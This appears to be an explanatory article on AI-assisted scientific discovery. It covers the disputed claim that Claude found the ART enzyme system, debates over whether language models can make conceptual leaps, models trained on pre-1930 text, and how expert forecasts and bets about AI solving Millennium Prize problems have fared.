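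At the same time, *Nature* published a paper on Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Clinical Laboratory International reports that one of Robin's agents analysed laboratory measurements of cells, and that people who analysed the same raw data confirmed its conclusions. AI can therefore help interpret experiments as well as propose them. Both papers call for better access to negative and unpublished results, which would address the gap that Bao and colleagues identified. According to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026), the developers designed both systems to assist scientists, not replace them.

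### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery in which people had given the AI much less direction. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one of the first results from a biology laboratory the company had set up that spring. Its scientists asked Claude agents to search public DNA databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

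About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 enzyme genes. *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* (Financial Express) reports that they narrowed 3,500 candidates down to 20. While examining phage DNA, one agent noticed a row of short, evenly spaced repeats next to genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the agent spotted the repeats "by eye".

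The arrangement looks like CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a larger system.

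The company's scientists then built the system in the laboratory and found that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA. This is evidence that the repeats are active, but it doesn't show what they do. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that ART "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", but called the finding preliminary. The Financial Express headline stated this possibility as fact, although nobody had shown that ART could edit a gene and other scientists had not yet reviewed the preprint. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that ART's usefulness is unclear because nobody knows what it does. In remarks that Anthropic released, the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study.

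Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that Claude was first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* story, reports that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work.

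The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports Mestre's claim that he first found these enzymes in 2022. He says his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found for itself. Mestre had worked with Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had used those drafts to train later models.

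Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. The first statement doesn't contradict Mestre, whose drafts were unpublished. Outsiders can't check the other two, just as they can't check OpenAI's denial in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

If Mestre's account is correct, ART was not new to the world, because his group had already found and recorded at least its main parts. It may still have been absent from Claude's corpus. Two groups that examine the same public data can find the same pattern independently, and Hindustan Times reports that a Stanford team had described a comparable but distinct system without Anthropic's help. If the agent did find ART independently, it went "beyond the data a person has seen" in both senses, because the databases were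 too large for anyone to read and contained a pattern that no published document described.

Mestre's dated drafts could show when his group reached its conclusions, but not whether Claude learned from them. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model that finished training before Mestre uploaded anything about the RNA. If that model also picked out ART, the agents wouldn't have needed his drafts. If it failed, the reason could be either the missing drafts or the older model being worse at biology.

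## Choosing questions and forming new concepts

Anthropic's scientists gave the agents that found ART an unusually open task, but the scientists still chose which family of enzymes to search. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and OpenAI's researchers took Navier–Stokes from a famous list. In each case, people chose the question, and the concepts needed to ask it already existed. The strongest claim about AI discovery is that a system will find an important question nobody has asked, or form the concept needed to ask it.

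Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, considers this necessary for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work that people can. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he says that AI systems can prove existing conjectures and play the board game Go at world-champion level, but he thinks they are far from being able to invent Go. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he also considers memory a weakness, because what a model finds on the internet doesn't change the model and is lost after the session.

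Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar complaint in a March 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*. He wrote that he had been an excellent student but a mediocre researcher, because school rewards people for answering questions and research depends on asking them. He thought developers were training models to be excellent students too. He wanted tests of whether a model can challenge what it learned in training and ask a question that opens up new research.

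Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who studies open-ended search, told TechCrunch that he agreed with Wolf. He added that training models to reason may make the problem worse, because a system that pursues a goal directly won't explore anything that doesn't seem to lead to it.

But asking and answering questions are less separate than Wolf suggests, since solving a hard problem usually requires asking smaller questions along the way. OpenAI's model posed, and apparently answered, its question about circuit size only because its matrix multiplication proof required it, though nobody has shown that the model recognised the question's importance. Most working scientists never meet Wolf's standard, so a model that fails it may still be as good as a typical researcher.

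### Three kinds of inference

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided reasoning into deduction, induction (the "generalisation" of the first section) and abduction. Compound K can illustrate all three:

| Kind of inference | What a farmer knows | What the farmer infers | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | K kills the fungus, and this field received K | The fungus in this field will die | Only if a premise is false |
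| Induction | The fungus died in all 40 fields that received K | K kills the fungus | The next field may be different |
| Abduction | K kills the fungus, and the fungus died in a field that nobody sprayed | K drifted over from the next farm | Frost may have killed the fungus |

The farmer's abduction uses only familiar causes. If the farmer could rule out drift, frost and everything else on the list, the explanation would have to be new. A virus that infects fungi would be a routine suggestion today, but a farmer in 1850 would have had to invent the idea of a virus.

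### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models cannot make this second kind of abduction. His example is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The argument has five premises:

1. A discovery goes from experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, by an intuitive jump. Deduction then leads from the axioms to predictions that people can test. Einstein drew this cycle in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine.
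2. Induction cannot explain the jump to general relativity, because there were hardly any observations that the old theory got wrong.
3. Deduction cannot explain it either, because deduction needs axioms to start from.
4. Einstein made the jump by abduction, which he did by imagining physical experiences.
5. Language models have no physical experience to draw on, so they cannot make such a jump.

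Zahavy's own history shows that the discovery was less sudden than the first premise suggests. Ernst Mach's earlier work had persuaded Einstein that physics should treat accelerating observers like any others. The mathematics of curved spaces already existed, and Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn it. In 1913 the two came close to the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein returned to them two years later. Much of the work was therefore borrowing, trial and error, and checking, all of which AI systems can now do to some extent.

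Einstein took the remaining step in 1907, with what he called the happiest thought of his life. He realised that a person falling off a roof would not feel gravity. Likewise, someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see objects drop to the floor as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable at any one place, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy's argument depends on whether a language model could have reached this principle.

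His second premise rests on how well Newton's theory worked. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turned by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory predicted, and astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. He rejects the idea, which he associates with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that discovery is a search for the shortest description of the data. He thinks such a search would have kept Newton's theory and added Vulcan.

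But a theory can fit the data and still leave a coincidence that hints at a better theory. In Newton's theory, an object has one mass that resists being pushed and another that gravity pulls on. Experiments had shown that the two are equal to within about one part in a billion, but the theory didn't explain why. The equivalence principle does, so there would have been some reason to try it even in a search for short descriptions.

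Zahavy replies that the simplicity appeared only at the end, after years of equations more complicated than Newton's. A search that accepts only immediate improvements would fail there, but AlphaZero's search could give up a piece to win later. A stronger form of his reply is that Einstein lacked feedback as clear as a win in chess. He had little evidence that he was on the right path until November 1915, when his equations gave the correct orbit for Mercury.

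The second premise also describes how developers train a model more than what the model can do afterwards. A trained model can look for contradictions between theories even if every prediction is accurate. Zahavy accepts that a model might detect the conflict between Maxwell's theory of light and Newton's absolute time, much as it would detect a bug in a program. He thinks it would not be able to choose the axioms to replace them.

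The third premise is sound, and Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the rest. But this doesn't mean that models are limited to induction and deduction. Nothing in the unit distance problem indicates that larger and larger number fields would help, so OpenAI's model had to guess that they might and then prove that they did. This guess resembles abduction, although it used only concepts already in the literature.

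Zahavy also grants models more ability than his title suggests. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that models can choose the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does in a diagnosis. He says that the ARC puzzles, in which the solver must find the hidden rule behind a few coloured grids, also require an abductive leap. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version. But Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, describe models' ability to reason this way as poorly understood and introduce a test of whether models can infer the hidden hypotheses behind behaviour they observe.

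The evidence for the last two premises is mainly Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention a similar story about the chemist August Kekulé, who credited his ring structure for benzene to a daydream of a snake biting its own tail. Kekulé told that story 25 years after publishing the structure. Even if both accounts are accurate, they don't show that nobody could reach the same ideas another way. Paul Dirac predicted antimatter in 1931 from the mathematics of an equation, without any bodily sensation to suggest it. Zahavy's own examples also include Johannes Kepler's Neoplatonic belief in the Sun's central place, which a model could find in a book.

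As a remedy, Zahavy proposes world models, AI systems that simulate an environment. He distinguishes Google's Veo, which generates video by predicting what usually comes next, from Genie, which lets an agent act inside the simulated scene. Such an agent could cut the cable of an imaginary lift and see what happens. A simulation learned from everyday video would not include relativity, but the thought experiment needs only ordinary falling objects. Zahavy reports no test of this idea, so nobody knows whether the agent would draw Einstein's conclusion.

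The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute him, because he limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that a jump in mathematics may start from something other than sensation. But the results do make it harder to believe that language models are "structurally incapable" of an inventive guess. Experiments are needed to find out whether the models could make a guess that replaces the basic concepts of physics.

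### Training a model on old text

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could derive something like general relativity on its own. He would consider a system that succeeded to be AGI.

The date matters because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it again in a 1911 paper on how gravity bends light. A corpus that includes the German physics journals up to 1911 would contain the jump that Zahavy thinks a model can't make. The system would still have to find the mathematics and the final equations. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but Zahavy already considers much of that work within reach. A test of the jump would need a corpus that stops before the 1907 paper.

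*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to pretend that it is an earlier year doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much difference that knowledge can make. In its experiment, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights was given pairs of rival explanations and asked which was the reinterpretation. One pair was dark energy and a kind of dust that would make distant exploding stars look dimmer. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the names, but only 48% when the researchers had replaced them. Guessing would give 50%. The model always recognised relativity, even without names, because the expression 1/√(1 − *v*²) identifies it.

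Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described their model, talkie, as the largest such model they knew of. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Michael Hla built GPT-1900 and a later version, *GPT-1905*, which was trained on roughly 40 billion tokens of text ending just before Einstein published special relativity.

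These corpora are tiny by modern standards. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 600 times as many as TypewriterLM had. Little of the old text is about physics. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus is digitised library books on all subjects, and scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13%. English text also leaves out most of what Einstein read and wrote.

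Scanning errors further reduce the value of the text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on multiple-choice school science questions:

| Model | Text ends | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
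|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-1900 did no better than that on the harder ones. Some questions assume later knowledge, which is unfair to the old models. When Levine and colleagues compared talkie with an otherwise identical model trained on web text, removing those questions roughly halved the gap between them.

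Later text also gets into the corpora through wrong dates in library records or modern introductions to old books. An early version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed, and the released model had also learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Hla discloses in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, so he trained a separate version without it.

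Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues had Claude score talkie's answers, and they say this inevitably affected its behaviour. If a model is later tested on whether it can discover relativity, a judge trained on modern physics could already have rewarded steps towards the theory without ever stating it. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid modern influence by training TypewriterLM on answers whose words came almost entirely from the old documents. Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions to go with those answers, and people checked them.

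The results so far are modest. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can reach inventions from after its cutoff, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's theoretical computer, but they report only a simpler experiment in programming. They gave models with no knowledge of digital computers a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few. In the best example, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that the model understands inverse functions, but all the correct programs were one line long or small changes to an example.

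If one of these models failed to derive general relativity, that would be almost no evidence about language models in general, since a person who couldn't answer school science questions would fail too. More training text would help only to a point. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, but nobody expects a model at that level to produce a new theory of gravity. A success would be much stronger evidence, provided researchers could search the corpus and rule out a leak.

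### Four obstacles to autonomous discovery

Researchers can look for the same weakness in current models. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) identify four obstacles that they think larger models and better software won't remove. They limit this claim to the natural sciences and don't dispute that AI can work autonomously in mathematics, where results can be checked quickly.

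The first obstacle is choosing the problem. A battery researcher can ask an AI system for a material that conducts ions well, but someone has to decide whether conductivity matters more than ease of manufacture. Bisht and colleagues worry that AI pushes people towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others. The range of topics, however, shrank by 4.63% with AI adoption. Scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in other ways, so AI didn't necessarily cause all of these differences.

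The second is what published papers leave out, which includes the failures that Bao and colleagues mentioned and the practical knowledge that laboratories pass on by example. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on records that included unpublished failed experiments, and it was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals. This supports the diagnosis, but it also suggests that laboratories could address the problem by recording their failures for models to learn from.

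Third, Bisht and colleagues suspect that training on people's preferences pushes models towards conventional ideas. They gave 102 papers in materials science and biology to 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses extending each paper. They measured how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. For the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models averaged 0.64, while repeated answers from one model averaged 0.72.

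They also calculated the effective number of different hypotheses, which would be one for ten copies of the same idea and ten for ten unrelated ideas. On the materials papers, this number was 2.9 for ten hypotheses from one model and only 3.6 for one hypothesis from each of ten models. The biology figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Asking ten models gave little more variety than asking one model ten times, which resembles the "hivemind" that Bao and colleagues found.

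The experiment doesn't establish why the hypotheses were similar. They all had to extend the same paper, so they were bound to have something in common, and the models had also learned from much of the same text. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would have to compare each model with its version from before that training. They would also need hypotheses from ten human specialists to know whether people do any better.

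The fourth obstacle is testing and feedback. Most tests reward one correct prediction, whereas a scientist has to change course over months as results come in. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The choice of model explained far more of the difference in success than the software around it did, which counts against the idea that better software alone would let existing models make discoveries. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also failed to change course, adding caveats to papers whose experiments needed redoing.

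Bisht and colleagues leave open the possibility of an autonomous AI scientist. They recommend training models with scientific simulators, giving agents a lasting record of what they believe and how strongly, and requiring them to register each hypothesis publicly before testing it. The register would also preserve the failures that journals leave out. If these measures work, they will show that the obstacles were faults in how developers build current systems rather than limits on what AI can do.

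### Looking for ideas that people would miss

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) try to overcome the third obstacle by looking for research ideas that make sense but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. They had a model break each of 16,068 papers about language models into its methods, then grouped these methods into 273 recurring "idea atoms".

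They then trained two small models, one to score whether a set of atoms could plausibly belong in the same paper and another to score how close the set is to what existing researchers have worked on. The system rates all 3.35 million combinations of three atoms and picks those that are plausible but far from anyone's past work. Claude then turns each of these into a short proposal.

Artiles and colleagues tested the scores by rebuilding the system using only papers from before 2025 and comparing its top 10,000 combinations with those in papers from 2025. When it ranked by plausibility alone, it found 762 of 2,424 combinations, about 36 times as many as random picks would. But 733 of these had already appeared in an earlier paper, leaving 29 new ones, compared with about 12 expected by chance. When the ranking also gave weight to combinations far from researchers' past work, the system found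 40 new ones, 3.2 times as many as expected by chance.

This is evidence that the scores can predict some new combinations, but it is weak evidence for the larger aim, because researchers did think of all 40 within a year. An idea that nobody would have had doesn't appear in next year's papers, so this kind of test can't count it as a success. Artiles and colleagues accept that the best test would be to follow the proposals for years and see which become productive.

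The system did produce more varied ideas than Claude. Its 300 proposals were equivalent to 225 different ones, by the same kind of measure Bisht and colleagues used. Claude's were equivalent to 57 when it chose each combination of atoms in a separate request, but 198 when it chose all 300 at once and could see what it had already picked. Much of the sameness therefore came from how people prompted Claude.

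Ten paid raters scored ten ideas from each method. The system's ideas and Claude's tied at an average of 4.03, while random combinations averaged 3.75. Random ideas may have done so well because Claude wrote up every proposal and could make an arbitrary combination sound reasonable. The random ideas did much worse after an automated system ran experiments on them, though another AI model judged those results. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas.

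Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that the system can only recombine concepts already in the literature. This is less restrictive than it sounds, since gravity, acceleration and the geometry of curved spaces were all in print before 1907. A similar system built from the physics papers of that time might have listed the three together. Someone would then have had to notice that combination among millions and see that gravity and acceleration might be the same thing.

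## How earlier forecasts of AI discovery have turned out

People would disagree about whether AI had come up with an important new question, so forecasts about famous open problems are easier to score. Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, several groups had estimated when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and most expected a long wait. Whether they were wrong depends partly on the resolution criteria, the written conditions for judging whether a forecast came true.

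### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The panel's 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mainly about geopolitics.

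In 2025 the institute asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030, the median expert gave 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, but a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the reasoning of Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel's research. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

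Mayland was cautious mainly because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a two-year wait between publication and acceptance, which nearly ruled out 2027. The Poincaré conjecture took seven years to get from publication to the institute's announcement. Mayland also noted that it was the only one of the seven Millennium problems that mathematicians had solved, and that the problems were on average about 100 years old. High scores on mathematical tests might mean little for problems that need deep thought over a very long time.

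Mayland gave a higher figure mainly because Demis Hassabis had said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem. He also considered Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. A machine might therefore be suited to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century. He guessed that other panellists gave lower figures because they had not seen Hassabis's remark or had given more weight to the Clay rules.

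AI researchers had been much more pessimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, had several questions on the subject, including *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). In June 2026 its forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. In November 2025 the median had been June 2035, so it moved six months later while AI was getting better at mathematics. But only 17 people had made forecasts by June, and 20 in November, so one or two people leaving could explain the change.

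The user isinlor (2020) posed the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, which applies whenever the next solution comes. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. On a related question, the median forecast for the next solution by anyone was September 2031.

### How wording decides the outcome

| Forecast | What has to happen | Position of OpenAI's proof in early December 2026 |
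|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 20% by 2030 | The Clay Institute accepts the solution. If AI only assisted, five specialists would have to agree that its part was original, important and probably impossible without AI | Not met, and impossible before September 2028 |
| Metaculus, 26.5% before 2030 | An AI system works independently, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publishes the proof | No journal is known to have published it, and people can dispute the independence |
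| isinlor's question, 38% | AI solves the next Millennium problem to fall | Probably met, if the proof stands and counts as the next solution |
| Researchers' survey, median of 2054 | AI solves an unsolved problem of Millennium difficulty | Apparently met, 28 years before the median |

So even if AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026, the LEAP forecast might not come true by 2030. Mayland treated the 2027 deadline as the end of that year. If the 2030 deadline works the same way, a qualifying outlet has to publish a solution by the end of 2028. Even then, if the Clay Institute takes as long as it did with the Poincaré conjecture, it will not accept the solution until 2033 at the earliest.

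The Metaculus question is easier to satisfy because it has no two-year wait, but harder because the AI must be "operating independently". A strict judge could decide that OpenAI's researchers helped the agents by redirecting them, while a lenient one could say that the agents did all the mathematics. LEAP avoids this dispute because substantial assistance from AI is enough, but its five specialists could disagree about whether people would have found the proof without AI.

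Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is another result that could fulfill the LEAP forecast, though there is no readable version to publish yet. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The proof is unlikely to satisfy the Metaculus wording because Alpöge chose the approach and steered the early work, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, as Hindustan Times reported.

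### The Brier score

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
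| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If the LEAP question resolves as "yes" for 2030, Mayland's 40% forecast will score much better than the panel's 20%. If the Clay Institute acts too late for a "yes", the panel will score better, even though AI will have done what most of the panel doubted.

Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off". But if he gave that figure in answer to the LEAP question, which has the same deadline, the two-year wait means that the question will almost certainly resolve "no" and he will score 0.005, which is excellent.

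Squaring the difference rewards people for stating what they believe. If an event has a 20% chance, a forecast of 20% will score 0.16 on average, which is better than 0.25 for a forecast of 50% or 0.20 for a forecast of 0%.

The average matters because a single event can't show which forecaster is better. If one forecaster correctly gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 50%, the first will score worse when the event happens, which is one time in five. Over ten independent events like this, the better forecaster would still have the worse average about 12% of the time. Over 100, that would almost never happen.

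However, forecasts about AI are not independent. If models improve faster than people expect, the same people will underestimate progress in mathematics, programming and revenue at once. Twenty such misses may provide little more evidence than two or three.

A joke from July 2026 shows how little one success can mean. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes a story by an internet user called Myk in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certify Alpöge's proof on 21 November 2026. In the story, Gödel's theorem falls the following February, which can't happen because it is already proved.

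### Daniel Litt's bet

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, who later checked the unit distance proof for OpenAI, mocked exaggerated claims about AI on social media. In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu proposed a bet, and Litt put money on his doubts.

Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, set out the terms of a bet. Besiroglu would win if, by March 2030, the best models could write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025. The models would have to do original research without detailed mathematical guidance and use no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt had suggested that limit as a rough estimate of what it costs for a top mathematician to write an *Annals* paper.

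They later clarified that one lucky paper would not be enough, because the bet was about a repeatable ability. But an exceptional result, such as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would count by itself. Litt would be the judge, and said he would favour Besiroglu in unclear cases.

According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750. Litt would break even at these odds if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding, since a 75% chance of winning $250 is worth the same as a 25% chance of losing $750.

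In an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026, Litt said that 25% felt a little low but was still roughly his view. He had asked models for ideas about deep open problems, and almost all their answers were nonsense. He predicted that AI working alone would solve none of the Millennium problems in the next ten years. If OpenAI's agents count as working alone and their proof is correct, his prediction turned out to be wrong within the year.

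Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes Litt's February 2026 statement that he now expected to lose the bet. He wrote that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. He conceded in early August, more than three years early, after OpenAI announced Astra's solutions to ten open problems.

Litt conceded before Besiroglu had technically won. He told Be Giant that what they had bet on "still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon. His concession is evidence that an informed sceptic changed his mind, not that models had reached the agreed standard. The Navier–Stokes proof would not have met the terms either, because it isn't number theory and cost several million dollars. The Riemann proof is in the right field, but Alpöge's guidance probably rules it out.

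Litt gave two reasons why he had been wrong. First, he had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models turned out to be good at only a small part of what mathematicians do. Second, like Dwarkesh Patel, he had noticed that the models had far more knowledge than any mathematician but didn't produce good mathematics, and concluded that they lacked important skills. Some of those skills were easier to acquire than he had expected, and the models could make up for the lack of others with their superhuman strengths.

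### Forecasts of a Riemann proof

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were further off. In November 2025, a small group of Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of December 2059. Zvi reports that the Metaculus date was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. He adds that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

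Specialists' forecasts were no better. In the Epoch interview, Litt gave a 15% chance that anyone would prove the hypothesis within ten years. Understanding AI quotes Terence Tao saying in March that mathematicians were "pretty sure" a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. In October, Tao suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports, and the proof appeared about five weeks later.

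Claude was wrong too. When a user asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later acknowledged that it should have treated the question as a hint that someone might already have a proof.

Litt also lost a second bet because of the proof. In December 2024 he had bet Matt Schwartz $200 at even odds that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. This may still have been a good bet. If the chance of a proof in those two years was 5%, Litt would have won such a bet 19 times out of 20.

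### Kevin Weil's "not there yet"

In January 2026 Kevin Weil, who had wrongly announced ten new Erdős solutions three months earlier, said of new discoveries, "I don't think models are there yet." Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026) quoted the remark from an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. A reader's comment under the story adds what the headline left out, that Weil was talking about a "game-changing" discovery and said he was optimistic that models would get there. He also thought that they could speed up science without reimagining a whole field as Einstein did.

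The unit distance disproof came four months later, and the Jacobian counterexample, Astra's ten solutions and the Navier–Stokes proof followed by September. If the headline meant that models could not make new discoveries, it was out of date by May.

Weil's actual statement is harder to fault, because he was describing the models available in January and didn't say when they would improve. People also disagree about which later results were major advances. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says the Jacobian counterexample did not change his view of what AI can do, because he would expect a machine to be good at searching through many polynomials.

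### Were forecasters too slow in general?

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting and is a member of the LEAP panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with the latest figures. He judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, that experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18 months.

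The table combines figures from Todd, Murphy and colleagues and the institute:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Median expert: 14% in 2026 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
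| Longest tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd also underestimated progress on both tests, though he had been more optimistic than most. He gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread low scores. If a score is doubling at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but someone who sees only a two-point gain will expect the next gain to be small too.

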